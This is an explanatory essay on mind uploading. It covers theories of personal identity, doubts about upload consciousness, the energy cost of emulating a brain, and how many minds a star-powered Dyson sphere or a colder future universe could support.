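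A pessimist can answer that the intermediate stages of gradual replacement preserve a person's identity. A ship remains the same ship when its crew replaces the planks one by one, but a replica built from scratch is a different ship. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) rejects this preference for the slow method. The comparison assumes that both procedures end with the same brain and the same psychological continuation, so the method alone would have to determine whether the person survives.

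The verdicts depend on what one thinks a person is. On the bodily view, a person survives only if their living brain or organism does. On the psychological view, a person survives only if their memories, character and intentions continue, with the right causes linking them. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that identity is not what matters in survival. He considered a case in which a person's brain hemispheres are transplanted into separate bodies and two people wake up. They can't both be the original, since they are different people, but in Parfit's view the original has lost nothing worth caring about by having two successors instead of one. If so, Dave can look forward to the lives of both BioDave and DigiDave, although strictly he may not be either of them.

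| View | Original survives the scan | Destructive scan | Neuron-by-neuron replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Original is the person | Death | Probably death, at no clear moment |
| Psychological | Both have a claim, and they can't both be right | Survival | Survival |
| Closest continuer | Original is the person | Survival, if only one copy runs | Survival |
| Parfit | Both preserve what matters | As good as survival | As good as survival |

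Parfit's view handles copies best, in the sense that it gives the same answer however many there are, but it does little to settle questions of property. Chalmers notes that it leaves open whether DigiDave, the upload, has the same rights as BioDave, the original, and a society with many copies would need rules about ownership. Professional philosophers also disagree about personal identity in general. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 34% leaned towards a psychological view and 17% towards a biological one. Asked about a teletransporter that destroys the body and rebuilds it from new matter, 38% chose survival and 31% chose death.

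A milder worry is that an upload in a generic body might lose some of the person's skills, because those skills are partly fitted to a particular set of muscles and senses. Zanichelli and colleagues report the counterargument that the brain matters most for identity, and that a simpler body would do if the emulated brain could adapt to it. But adapting requires synapses to change, so a frozen emulation could not do it.

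Chalmers leans towards thinking that destructive uploading is survival, but says he would hesitate before trying it. He would happily choose gradual replacement. That method looks safest to philosophers, but it is the one engineers are furthest from offering. It would need tiny devices that attach themselves to living neurons, learn what each one does, and take over. Replacing 1% of the brain a month would mean replacing about 330 neurons every second. Unlike a scan, the devices could observe each neuron at work, so they might pick up the learning rules that a dead brain does not reveal.

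### What the doubts do to the forecast

A society that doubts whether uploads are conscious, or whether anyone survives the procedure, may refuse to upload. Chalmers expects these doubts to fade once people have friends and relatives who behave normally after chips replace some of their neurons. He is probably right that they would, but each chip does the same job as the neuron it replaced, so the friends and relatives would behave normally whether or not they were conscious. Their behaviour therefore can't settle the question, and people could become convinced and upload in large numbers even if the doubts were correct.

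Destructive scanning would not introduce people to uploading so gently. The family would see a dead body and a talking machine, and many people would say no. Even in a sceptical society, though, some dying people would keep volunteering, since they would lose little by trying even if they thought it would probably fail. Others might send a copy to the stars as something like a child, without expecting to go themselves. Doubt might therefore only slow uploading, unless the society banned it.

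Experts could easily still disagree about these questions when uploading becomes possible. They already disagree widely about consciousness in AI built from scratch. *AI and Consciousness* records that Chalmers in 2023 gave about a 25% chance of conscious AI within a decade, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton asserted in 2025 that it already existed. So a society may well divide, with some people uploading and others believing that those people have killed themselves and left clever machines behind.

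Even if most people doubted uploading and refused it, uploads would not stay few for long, because they could copy themselves. Suppose that one person in a thousand uploads, out of a population of ten billion, and that every upload, including the copies, makes one copy of itself a year. With enough hardware, the ten million uploads would pass ten billion in ten years. The doubters could go from a large majority to a minority without anyone changing their mind.

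### Expansion without experience

If the doubters are right and the copies feel nothing, they could still build starships and settle planets. Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do and consciousness by what it is like to be that system, and flying a spacecraft depends only on what a system can do. An unconscious upload of an engineer would find the same fault in a fuel pump as the original would, and write the same letters home about the beauty of Saturn's rings. Tononi and Koch describe such a system, a network that matches all of a person's behaviour with a Φ of zero, and call it a perfect zombie.

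Consciousness may do something useful that machines without it could not do. If so, unconscious uploads would fall short in some visible way, and their makers would notice and could stop or try again. The danger is a defect that never shows up in behaviour, because no behavioural test would catch it and the uploads would report that nothing was wrong.

If uploads are not conscious, a society that put all its members through destructive scanning would kill itself without anybody noticing. The machines would carry on its laws and research, and might fill a galaxy in which nobody enjoyed or suffered anything. If uploads are conscious, a society that made the opposite mistake might delete them by the billion, or make them do jobs that no person would accept. Both mistakes get worse as the number of copies grows.

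Astronomers could not tell these cases apart, because their telescopes would detect the same missing starlight, waste heat and engine exhaust whether or not the machines were conscious. The cases might differ in efficiency, since Tononi and Koch note that a network without feedback generally needs many more parts to match one with feedback. But a distant observer who saw extra heat could not tell whether it came from less efficient machines or from a larger number of minds. Examining one of the machines would help only someone who already had the right theory of consciousness and could check the machine's wiring against that theory.

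## How much energy does one uploaded mind need?

A living brain runs on about 20 watts. Emulating one at normal speed on today's chips would take roughly 7 to 28 megawatts, as much as thousands of homes use. Uploading would save energy only if computers became thousands of times more efficient, or if a mind needed far less computing than neuroscientists expect.

### How much computing a brain takes

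Engineers measure a computer's speed in *FLOPS*, or floating-point operations per second. One operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Nobody knows how many FLOPS it would take to emulate a human mind, because nobody knows how much of the brain's detail the emulation must include.

In their 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. They multiplied the number of parts in the model by the operations each part needs per step and by the number of steps per second. A model that follows the electric currents in every short stretch of every neuron has about 10¹⁵ stretches. At 1,000 operations per stretch per step and 10,000 steps a second, it needs 10²² FLOPS.

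The last column below converts their figures to power, using the efficiency of Nvidia's B200, a 2024 AI chip. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) puts it at 0.44 joules per trillion operations.

| What the model follows | FLOPS | Working memory (petabytes) | Power for the arithmetic alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 0.05 | 440 watts |
| Every neuron's spikes | 10¹⁸ | 8 | 440 kilowatts |
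| Currents inside every neuron | 10²² | 10 | 4.4 gigawatts |
| Chemicals in every part of the cell | 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 4.4 terawatts |
| States and positions of proteins | 10³⁰ | 1,000,000 | 440,000 terawatts |

The last of these would take more than twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Most of the roadmap's experts favoured intermediate levels, which run from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOPS, a ten-million-fold range.

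Other estimates start from observed brain activity. AI Impacts (2015) estimated how often signals pass between neurons, then assumed that brains combine communication and arithmetic in the same proportion as computers, to get 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS. Nobody had checked that assumption. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026) argues against rating brains in FLOPS, since neurons work by analogue, partly random chemistry and don't do arithmetic. A FLOPS figure therefore describes a computer that imitates a brain, and a less efficient imitation needs more FLOPS.

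### The least heat a computer can give off

The Landauer limit, the minimum heat for each erased bit, is named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, who published it in 1961.

Imagine a memory cell made from a box with a single gas molecule in it. If the molecule is in the left half, the cell holds a 0, and if it is in the right half, a 1. Erasing the cell means making sure that the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it started. A piston can do this by pushing in from the right until only the left half remains. At temperature T, a single molecule in a volume V pushes back with pressure kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume halves gives:

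E = kT ln 2

The molecule has no more energy at the end than at the start, so all of that work leaves the box as heat. A cleverer mechanism could not avoid this heat, because the cell has gone from two possible states to one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much disorder as the cell has lost.

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the limit is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so 20 watts allows at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. (Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) uses 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is too low, so its ceiling is more than twice as high.) A brain therefore can't carry out 10²⁵ or 10³⁰ irreversible operations a second. Molecules in a brain collide and rebound without erasing anything, but an ordinary computer simulating them erases bits at every step. The largest figures in the table are for tracking molecules, which may take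 far more operations than thinking does.

The ceiling works out to 40 million erasures a second for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the classic detailed model of a neuron's electrical behaviour, take 1.2 million operations per simulated second. Running them for every synapse would leave about 33 erasures per operation. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that even a crude four-bit operation switches at least 30 transistors. A conventional computer running the equations at body temperature would thus use about 18 watts even if every switch were as efficient as physics allows, so by that standard the brain is already very efficient.

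Sandberg also estimated a lower bound on the power needed. In one simple model of a neural network, each spike destroys about one bit of information about the network's previous state. If 100 billion neurons each fire about once a second, the brain erases 10¹¹ bits a second, which takes at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts. He calls this a very weak bound, since a working computer would erase far more bits, but it leaves room for an upload to use far less than the brain's 20 watts.

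### One mind on today's chips

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of what humanity uses. Sandberg replied that the world's computers then averaged 25 billionths of a joule per operation, so 10 terawatts would support 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPS, more than most estimates of the brain's computing capacity. Good graphics chips were already some 600 times more efficient than average. At 10¹⁸ FLOPS, they would have needed about 40 megawatts for the arithmetic, 1/250,000 of Krauss's figure.

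The estimate of 7 to 28 megawatts rests on these assumptions:

- The emulation has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, models currents in a few sections of each neuron, and runs at the speed of a living brain. Its synapses can learn.
- Each synapse takes up 20 to 30 bytes, which record where it leads, how strong it is and what has happened to it recently. That makes 3 to 5 petabytes.
- The computer updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. This brings the arithmetic down to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOPS.
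- The chips are Nvidia H100s, which use 700 watts each, hold 80 gigabytes of fast memory and manage about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS on this sort of work.

Holding 3.2 petabytes in memory would take about 40,000 chips drawing 28 megawatts, though the arithmetic alone would need fewer than 8,000 chips. Holding 5 petabytes would raise the power to 44 megawatts. If the emulation could do without three-quarters of its synapses, presumably the weakest, the 3.2-petabyte case would need only 10,000 chips and 7 megawatts, but nobody has tested whether a mind would survive that. Cooling and the rest of the machinery could nearly double any of these power figures. The newer B200 chip has more memory per watt and would cut them by about 40%.

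The third assumption saves a great deal of energy. A typical simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although a signal arrives at each one only about once a second. The brain's signal rate couldn't be much higher. Sandberg reports that if neurons averaged more than about three spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

Judging by existing machines, the estimate seems about right. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, which a single mind might fill, and draws around 30 megawatts. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a simulation of 86 billion very simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The simulation needed at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes, which have 2.7 petabytes of memory between them. On 18,432 nodes it ran at about 1% of their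 peak speed, because fetching data from memory takes much longer than doing the calculations.

An upload would need more memory than this simulation did. The simulation's synapses never change, so instead of storing them, Feng and colleagues generate them at random from a stored seed number and regenerate the same ones whenever a neuron fires. In a test on part of the network, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of what it had been. Random generation can't reproduce a particular person's synapses, which have been shaped by that person's life.

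Moving data also takes more energy than calculating with it. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching a 16-bit number from a chip's main memory takes about 500 times as much energy as an operation on it. A synapse avoids this transfer because it stores the strength of a connection where it applies it. The problem is getting worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while the rate at which memory can deliver data has grown only 1.6-fold.

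Even a paused mind uses power if it is stored on spinning disks. A large modern disk drive draws 0.23 watts per terabyte when idle, so storing a mind of 3 to 5 petabytes would take 0.7 to 1.2 kilowatts, about 35 to 60 times what a living brain uses. A paused crew on a long voyage would need storage that keeps its data with the power off.

### When would uploading save energy?

That depends on what the upload replaces:

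| Living alternative | Power | Improvement needed, starting from 7–28 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 watts | 350,000 to 1.4 million times |
| Whole body | 100 watts | 70,000 to 280,000 times |
| Average person's share of world energy use | 2,500 watts | 2,800 to 11,000 times |

The 2,500 watts comes from dividing roughly 20 terawatts among eight billion people. It is the fairest comparison for uploads on Earth, because they would no longer need houses, cars or tractors. The figure is similar on a ship that grows its own food. If crops turn about 1% of the light they receive into food, a 100-watt body needs 10,000 watts of light, from which 20%-efficient solar panels could make 2,000 watts of electricity. An upload that used less than that would need less light than a person.

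An uploaded mind would also need a virtual world to live in. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing one would take several hundred trillion FLOPS, which they considered a tiny addition to the computing needed for the brain. At 400 trillion FLOPS, it would take three H100 chips drawing 2,100 watts. That would use about the whole power allowance unless many minds shared one world.

Chips have quickly become more energy-efficient. An Nvidia chip from 2016 used 14 joules per trillion operations, 32 times as much as the B200 of 2024. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) estimates that the brain performs 40,000 trillion operations per joule and that the graphics chips of 2012 were a million to ten million times less efficient. The B200 is only about 18,000 times less efficient than the brain, ignoring memory. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the most powerful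 AI supercomputers became 1.34 times more efficient each year between 2019 and 2025, mainly because of new chips. At that rate, an upload's energy use would fall to one person's share of world energy use in about 30 years, and to that of a brain alone in 44 to 48 years.

The trend probably won't last that long. Ho and colleagues estimate that *CMOS*, the transistor technology in nearly all chips, can become only about 200 times more efficient than it was in 2023. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy so that random heat doesn't flip it. Every operation also charges and discharges wires, and the energy this takes per millimetre has hardly fallen in the past 10 to 20 years.

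A 200-fold improvement would cut one upload's power use to between 35 and 140 kilowatts, still at least 14 times a person's share. Ho and colleagues aimed to estimate the limit to within a factor of ten, but even a limit ten times higher would leave an upload using at least 3.5 kilowatts, still more than a person's share. If these figures are roughly right, an emulation this detailed would never save energy on ordinary chips.

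*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) leaves even less room for improvement, putting the floor for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation, only about four times better than the B200. Ho and colleagues' limit works out at 0.2 femtojoules. They assumed four-bit arithmetic, which takes less energy than the B200's 16-bit arithmetic, but that explains only part of the difference. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that faster chips have generally cost more and used more energy.

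### Getting below the limit of ordinary chips

One option is hardware that works more like a brain. *Neuromorphic* chips keep memory next to the processors and do work only when a simulated neuron fires. Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic machine, has room for 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. Holding a human brain's synapses would take about 1,330 of these machines, which would draw up to 3.5 megawatts, half the lowest estimate for H100s. But *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) points out that such chips are still digital CMOS and face the same physical limits. Getting past those limits would take new kinds of device.

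Devices as efficient as neurons must be possible, because the brain is made of them. An old civilisation that could manufacture them would run an upload on 20 watts, a fifth of what a human body uses.

A simpler model might also help. Izhikevich's neuron model reproduces most of the firing patterns of the Hodgkin-Huxley model with 13 operations per simulated millisecond instead of 1,200, but this 92-fold saving does little here because synapses account for most of the memory. A much coarser model, which follows only groups of neurons, needs 50 terabytes of memory. That still takes 625 H100s drawing 440 kilowatts, though the arithmetic alone would need only eight chips. With Ho and colleagues' 200-fold improvement, it would draw about 2.2 kilowatts, close to a person's share. However, this model has one connection for every 17 real synapses, so it may lose the details that make somebody a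 particular person.

AI built from scratch doesn't have to simulate a person's brain. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. An upload of that person would sort the list the slow way, simulating billions of neurons to place each item, unless it used a separate program.

The most radical energy saving would come from *reversible computing*. The Landauer limit applies only to erased bits, so a computer that never discards information could in principle avoid it. An ordinary AND gate discards information because it takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, the input could have been any of three pairs of bits. A reversible gate keeps enough extra bits to recover the inputs. The computer can clear those bits without erasing them by copying out its answer and then running the whole calculation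 backwards, which returns its memory to its starting state.

Ho and colleagues left reversible machines out of their estimate because building them would require a substantial redesign of today's chips. A reversible machine would still erase bits when correcting errors and when the task itself requires discarding information. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, treats the erasure required by the task as the minimum that remains when the hardware wastes nothing. For a mind, the best available guess at that minimum is Sandberg's figure of one bit erased per spike.

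Reversible circuits also have to run slowly, because they save energy by moving electric charge gently and recovering it afterwards. In the simplest designs, running ten times slower cuts the energy of each operation tenfold and the power a hundredfold. A civilisation in no hurry could get ten times as much thinking out of the same energy by running its minds at a tenth of the speed.

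## How many minds could one star support, and where and when would they run best?

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 20 trillion times what humanity uses, and almost all of it goes into empty space. A civilisation could capture that light with a Dyson sphere and run minds on it. The number of minds would depend on how much power each one needs. It would also depend on how cold the computers are, because the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with temperature.

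### How much computing a star allows

In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), the astronomer Jason Wright calculated the most computing a Dyson sphere could do. He did this by tracking *entropy*, a measure of disorder. Erasing a bit moves k ln 2 of entropy out of the computer's memory. Under the second law of thermodynamics, that entropy can't disappear, so the sphere has to radiate it away.

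Heat radiation with energy E and temperature T carries an entropy of (4/3)E/T. A sphere around a star of power L therefore sends out (4/3)L/T of entropy every second. Some of this arrived with the starlight, which brings in (4/3)L/T* because it left the star at the higher temperature T*. The difference, (4/3)(L/T − L/T*), is the room left over for erased bits, and dividing it by k ln 2 gives:

r = (4/3) × (L / kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

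Here r is the largest number of bits the sphere can erase per second, L is the star's power in watts, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T and T* are the temperatures in kelvin of the sphere's outer surface and the star's surface. The term in the last brackets is close to 1 for any sphere much cooler than its star.

The factor of 4/3 makes erasing a bit appear to take a quarter less energy than the Landauer limit allows. Wright explains that the limit still holds because it applies to each small parcel of heat at the temperature at which it leaves. Radiation from a warm surface behaves as if part of its heat had left while the surface was cooler.

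A sphere can't store energy for long, so it has to radiate as much as it absorbs. Its temperature is therefore T = T*√(R*/R), where T* is the star's surface temperature, R* is the star's radius and R is the sphere's radius. The Earth is 215 solar radii from the Sun's centre, and the Sun's surface is at 5,770 K, so a sphere at the Earth's distance would settle at about 390 K, or 120 °C. (The Earth is cooler because it absorbs sunlight over the area of a disc but radiates heat from its whole surface, which has four times the area.) With these numbers, the formula for the erasure rate gives about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, got about 10⁴⁷ for a sphere at 290 K, using a simpler treatment of sunlight.

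These figures are upper bounds because Wright assumes perfect engines, computers that work at the Landauer limit, and optical circulators, which steer light one way and so keep the sphere's heat from falling back on the star. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) puts the energy use of today's best logic gates at typically 100,000 times the limit, and Scharf and Witkowski put an average modern computer's at millions of times.

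### Counting the inhabitants

Suppose an efficient upload needs 10²⁰ bit erasures a second. Modelling every neuron's spikes takes about 10¹⁸ operations a second, so this allows 100 erased bits per operation. That is optimistic, since Scharf and Witkowski estimate about 1,000 bit operations for a standard 32-bit calculation, which would cut the number of minds tenfold.

The table compares these uploads with less efficient ones and with living people. Except in the first row, it assumes uploads get their electricity from solar panels that are 20% efficient. The living people each need 10 kilowatts of sunlight to grow their food.

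| Inhabitants | Sunlight each | Number around the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads at 10²⁰ erasures a second, at the physical limit | 0.3 watts | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Uploads on hardware as efficient as a brain | 100 watts | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Living people | 10 kilowatts | 4 × 10²² |
| Uploads on the best ordinary chips that physics seems to allow | 175–700 kilowatts | 5 × 10²⁰ to 2 × 10²¹ |
| Uploads on today's chips | 35–140 megawatts | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

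One star could support at least 3,500 times as many living people as uploads on today's chips, and about 34,000 times as many efficient uploads as living people. Growing food wastes a lot of light, but today's chips waste far more power.

Food is only the minimum a person needs. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) gives a much smaller population for a Dyson sphere of space habitats, about 10¹⁶ people living at a very high standard on 0.75% of the Sun's power. Each would use about 300 megawatts, over 100,000 times the present average. At that rate, the whole Sun would support about 10¹⁸ people, fewer than the uploads it could run on today's chips. Uploads may want luxuries too, but virtual ones would probably take less power.

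Matter might run out before light does. At the 100 tonnes of ship per person that Hein estimates for living travellers, 4 × 10²² people would need habitats weighing as much as two Jupiters, more than all the Sun's planets put together. If each efficient upload ran on a computer as heavy as a human brain, 1.3 × 10²⁷ of those computers would weigh about as much as Jupiter, which is mostly hydrogen and helium and so a poor source of building material. One Earth's mass of building material would be enough for about 6 × 10¹⁹ living people or 4 × 10²⁴ brain-weight uploads. Uploads would still far outnumber living people, but both totals are far below what the light would allow.

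The number of uploads also depends on how fast they run, because the star limits only the total amount of thinking. The sunlight that runs 10²⁷ minds at normal speed could run 10²⁴ minds a thousand times faster, or 10³⁰ minds a thousand times slower if there were enough memory to hold them all. Fast minds would experience long delays when communicating across the sphere. A radio message takes 17 minutes to cross a sphere the size of the Earth's orbit, which would feel like eleven and a half days to a mind running a thousand times faster than normal.

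### One shell or several

The programmer Robert Bradbury suggested building several Dyson spheres one inside another, like Russian dolls, and called the result a *Matrioshka brain*. Each shell would run its computers on the waste heat of the shell inside it. The idea seems efficient because a single shell radiates heat that a colder one could still use.

Wright found that at the Landauer limit, extra shells don't increase the total computing. Suppose an inner shell at temperature T₁ catches the starlight and passes its heat to an outer shell at T₂. The inner shell's computing is proportional to 1/T₁ − 1/T*, where T* is the star's temperature, and the outer shell's is proportional to 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. When these are added, the T₁ terms cancel, leaving 1/T₂ − 1/T*, which the outer shell could have done alone. The inner shell only moves some of the work closer to the star, and if the engines are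 less than perfect, it reduces the total.

Nesting shells makes more sense when computers are far from the limit, as today's are. If each operation takes a fixed amount of energy at any temperature, the same energy can run more operations by passing through several machines. Heat leaving a shell at 1,000 K can still drive an engine in a shell at 300 K. Wright calculates that five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K, would extract useful work equal to 3.6 times the star's output, compared with just under 1 times for a single shell. Infinitely many shells between the same temperatures would extract only 5.4 times the star's output.

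Even that modest gain requires huge cold shells. The first two shells supply 1.5 of the 3.6 and would both fit within the inner solar system, but the shell at 10 K would have a radius about 1,550 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. A civilisation with poor computers might sensibly build two or three shells, but it would do far better to improve the computers.

### Close in or far out

A larger sphere is colder, so it can erase more bits with the same light. Refrigerating a smaller sphere doesn't help because, as *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) explains, a machine that erases bits at a low temperature and pumps the heat to a warmer radiator must use at least the Landauer energy for the radiator's temperature.

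Larger spheres, however, add little computing for the extra material they need. The temperature falls only with the square root of the distance, so a sphere 100 times further out than the Earth would be at 39 K and do about ten times as much computing as one at the Earth's distance. It would need 10,000 times the area, and probably 10,000 times the material. Wright finds that doubling the computing of a large complete sphere generally takes 16 times the mass.

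A civilisation with only a little material would compute the most by placing its machines as close to the star as they can survive. A small satellite far away runs more efficiently, but not by enough to make up for how little light it catches. The formula puts the ideal spot for computing less than two solar radii from the Sun's centre, where the temperature would be about 4,300 K, too hot even for a mechanical computer made of tungsten. A growing civilisation would therefore fill the hottest usable orbits first, and would gain from spreading outwards only after its machines had begun to block one another's light.

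The astronomer Michael Garrett (2026) argues the opposite in *Slysh haloes*. He expects mature civilisations to compute in the cold outskirts of their planetary systems, at between 28 and 5 K. One joule can erase about 30 times as many bits at 10 K as at room temperature. Far enough from the Sun, superconductors also work without refrigeration. High-temperature types do so beyond about nine times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and niobium beyond about 900 times. The machines would be thin-film sheets that collect sunlight and radiate heat from the same surface.

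Garrett answers the objection about mass by calculating how much film would be needed. At 5 grams per square metre, roughly what today's solar sails weigh, enough film to radiate away humanity's present power use at 12 K would weigh a fifth as much as Halley's comet. Radiating away all the Sun's light at that temperature would take 0.4 Jupiter masses of film. A faint red dwarf would need only a fifth of an Earth mass, because it emits much less light.

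Garrett and Wright agree about the physics but disagree about whether material or energy is scarce. Small hot spheres do the most computing per kilogram, while large cold ones do the most per joule. But the haloes that Garrett considers most practical use at most a ten-thousandth of their star's light, and a civilisation that lets the rest escape isn't short of energy. Garrett's figures for film imply that a sheet at the Earth's distance from the Sun could do about 20,000 times as much computing as the same sheet at 12 K. The energy argument for cold machines only becomes strong once a civilisation uses nearly all its star's light, which would require moving planets' worth of material. Until then, superconductors are a better reason to build farther out, if they make much better computers.

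The minds could also be far apart. Around the Sun, the 12 K zone lies at roughly 550 times the Earth's distance, so a message takes over six days to cross from one side to the other. That delay hardly matters to minds living in separate communities, but a single mind spread across the zone would have to think very slowly if all its parts needed to stay in step.

Astronomers usually look for life in a star's *habitable zone*, where a planet's surface could have liquid water. Scharf and Witkowski propose the broader idea of *computational zones*, which are any environments where computation can take place, and where water matters only if the computers are made of cells. They describe these zones by their supply of energy, by the number of physical states available to hold information and how fast those states can change, and by the material that does the computing.

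This opens up places that would suit living people poorly. A *brown dwarf* is a ball of gas too small to burn hydrogen as a star does, so it glows only faintly, with leftover heat. Any planet warm enough for liquid water would have to orbit dangerously close to it. A computing sphere around a brown dwarf could be a tenth the size of the Earth's orbit, use 1% of the material of a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and run at a cold 53 to 156 K. Even if the brown dwarf emits only 10²¹ watts, the bottom of the range that Scharf and Witkowski give, Wright's formula allows about 2 × 10²² efficient uploads. That is about half the number of living people the Sun could support, on less than a hundred-thousandth of the light.

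### The cold edge of the galaxy

In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Milan Ćirković and Bradbury apply the advantage of computing at low temperatures to the whole Milky Way. A solid object drifting between the stars is warmed mainly by starlight, which gets weaker away from the crowded centre. In the outermost regions, its temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of its distance from the centre, so an object four times as far out has half the absolute temperature and can process twice as much information per joule. They conclude that computing civilisations will tend to leave their home stars and move to the galaxy's rim.

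The move needn't take much energy, they argue, because a civilisation of software could travel slowly as stored information and would need energy mainly to speed up and slow down. The rim also has fewer exploding stars, and its gas contains more unburnt hydrogen, which a civilisation could fuse without wasting the energy as stars do. But a shortage of matter would stop the migration. The density of stars in the galaxy's disc falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 10,000 light years from the centre, so at twice the Sun's distance the disc has roughly a twelfth as many stars per unit area as it has near the Sun.

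Moving to the edge of the galaxy would bring a much smaller thermodynamic gain than the distance suggests. No radiator can get colder than the *cosmic microwave background*, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, now at 2.7 K. According to Garrett, a dark object far from any star in our part of the galaxy would settle at about 3.5 to 4 K, so moving from there to the edge would improve efficiency by 30 to 50%. Moving from the Earth's distance from the Sun to the outer fringe of the solar system could improve it about a hundredfold.

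A second difficulty is that Ćirković and Bradbury give the temperature of an object that generates no heat, whereas a working computer heats itself. As Wright notes, the temperature that matters is that of the machine's surface, which depends on its power and its radiating area. A civilisation powered by a star at the galactic rim would need the same enormous sphere to cool to 10 K as one powered by a star near the Sun.

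The most controversial of Ćirković and Bradbury's eight assumptions, by their own account, is the last, that all advanced civilisations will try to process information as efficiently as possible. Even a civilisation that did so would have little reason to cross the galaxy for the cold alone. Safety from stellar explosions seems a better motive for leaving, though Ćirković and Bradbury expect such civilisations to be able to protect themselves from any single explosion.

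### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilisation may gain more by running its minds later. The microwave background cools as the universe expands, so the energy needed to erase a bit should fall too. *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe* (2026) confirms a version of this for standard models of the universe, using the temperature that physicists assign to the cosmic horizon.

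Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) conclude in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilisation wanting to compute as much as possible should gather fuel now and then *aestivate*, as some animals do through a hot summer, until the universe is colder. After about 1.4 trillion years the background temperature will reach a minimum of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, because an accelerating universe produces a little radiation at its horizon. That is 10³⁰ times colder than today, so a joule could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits. At that temperature, the Earth's mass converted into energy could power more computing than the whole observable universe could today.

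Uploads would be good at waiting, since a paused mind doesn't experience it. They would not lose much fuel either, because a typical star radiates away less than a thousandth of its mass in its lifetime. But they would need some way to turn the rest into energy. They would also need to leave machines to guard the fuel from others, and to agree not to start early.

The gain of 10³⁰ from waiting is a theoretical maximum that no civilisation could reach. At the lowest temperature, a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies would have to wait 100 quadrillion years after each erasure for the heat to escape. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, most memory errors come from particles tunnelling through barriers rather than from heat, so further cooling stops helping. Sandberg and colleagues' more realistic estimate therefore assumes that computing starts at that temperature, about 270 billion years from now,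 for a gain of roughly 270 million. If protons decay after 10³³ years, as some theories predict, the civilisation would have to use its fuel faster. Its own heat would then warm it to about 8 millionths of a kelvin, and the gain would fall to around 360,000.

### Why there is no need to sleep

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that the argument gets the price of erasure wrong. Charles Bennett is one of the founders of the theory of reversible computing. The three checked with Sandberg that they had summarised his case fairly, and then went after the assumption that the disorder from erased bits can only go into the microwave background. Their reasoning runs like this:

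1. What an erasure really uses up is order. For a memory to lose one bit of disorder, something else has to gain at least one bit.
2. If that something is a vast bath of radiation that is already as disordered as its energy allows, the only way to add disorder is to add heat. One bit then costs kT ln 2, which is cheaper when the bath is colder. This is the case that Sandberg and colleagues have in mind.
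3. Today's universe is full of other places to put disorder, because so much of it is out of balance. When there is a hot body and a cold one, an engine running between them can power the erasing, and the disorder can go into the cold body. This can continue until both are at the same temperature.
4. The number of bits erased depends only on how far out of balance the two bodies were to begin with. The temperature of the background doesn't come into it, so the number is the same now as it would be in a trillion years.
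5. No energy has left for deep space, so a civilisation that erases bits in this way has given up nothing that it could have gained by waiting.

A perfect engine running between a tonne of water at 87 °C and another at 7 °C could power about 7 × 10²⁷ erasures by the time both reached 47 °C, enough to run one efficient upload for about two years. The two tonnes of water would still hold all their heat. If somebody then insulated them until the background fell to 10⁻⁸ K, the heat flowing out could power roughly 10⁴⁰ more erasures, and the two years of thinking would not have reduced that number.

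Bennett and colleagues accept that once everything within reach is at one temperature, a civilisation can erase far more bits by waiting for a colder background. They think a civilisation could delay reaching this point by enclosing some of the background radiation in a box and running engines against it as one more body, for as long as it had spare matter to build boxes. It would have to choose between computing now and computing later only once it controlled all the matter it could reach and had exhausted it.

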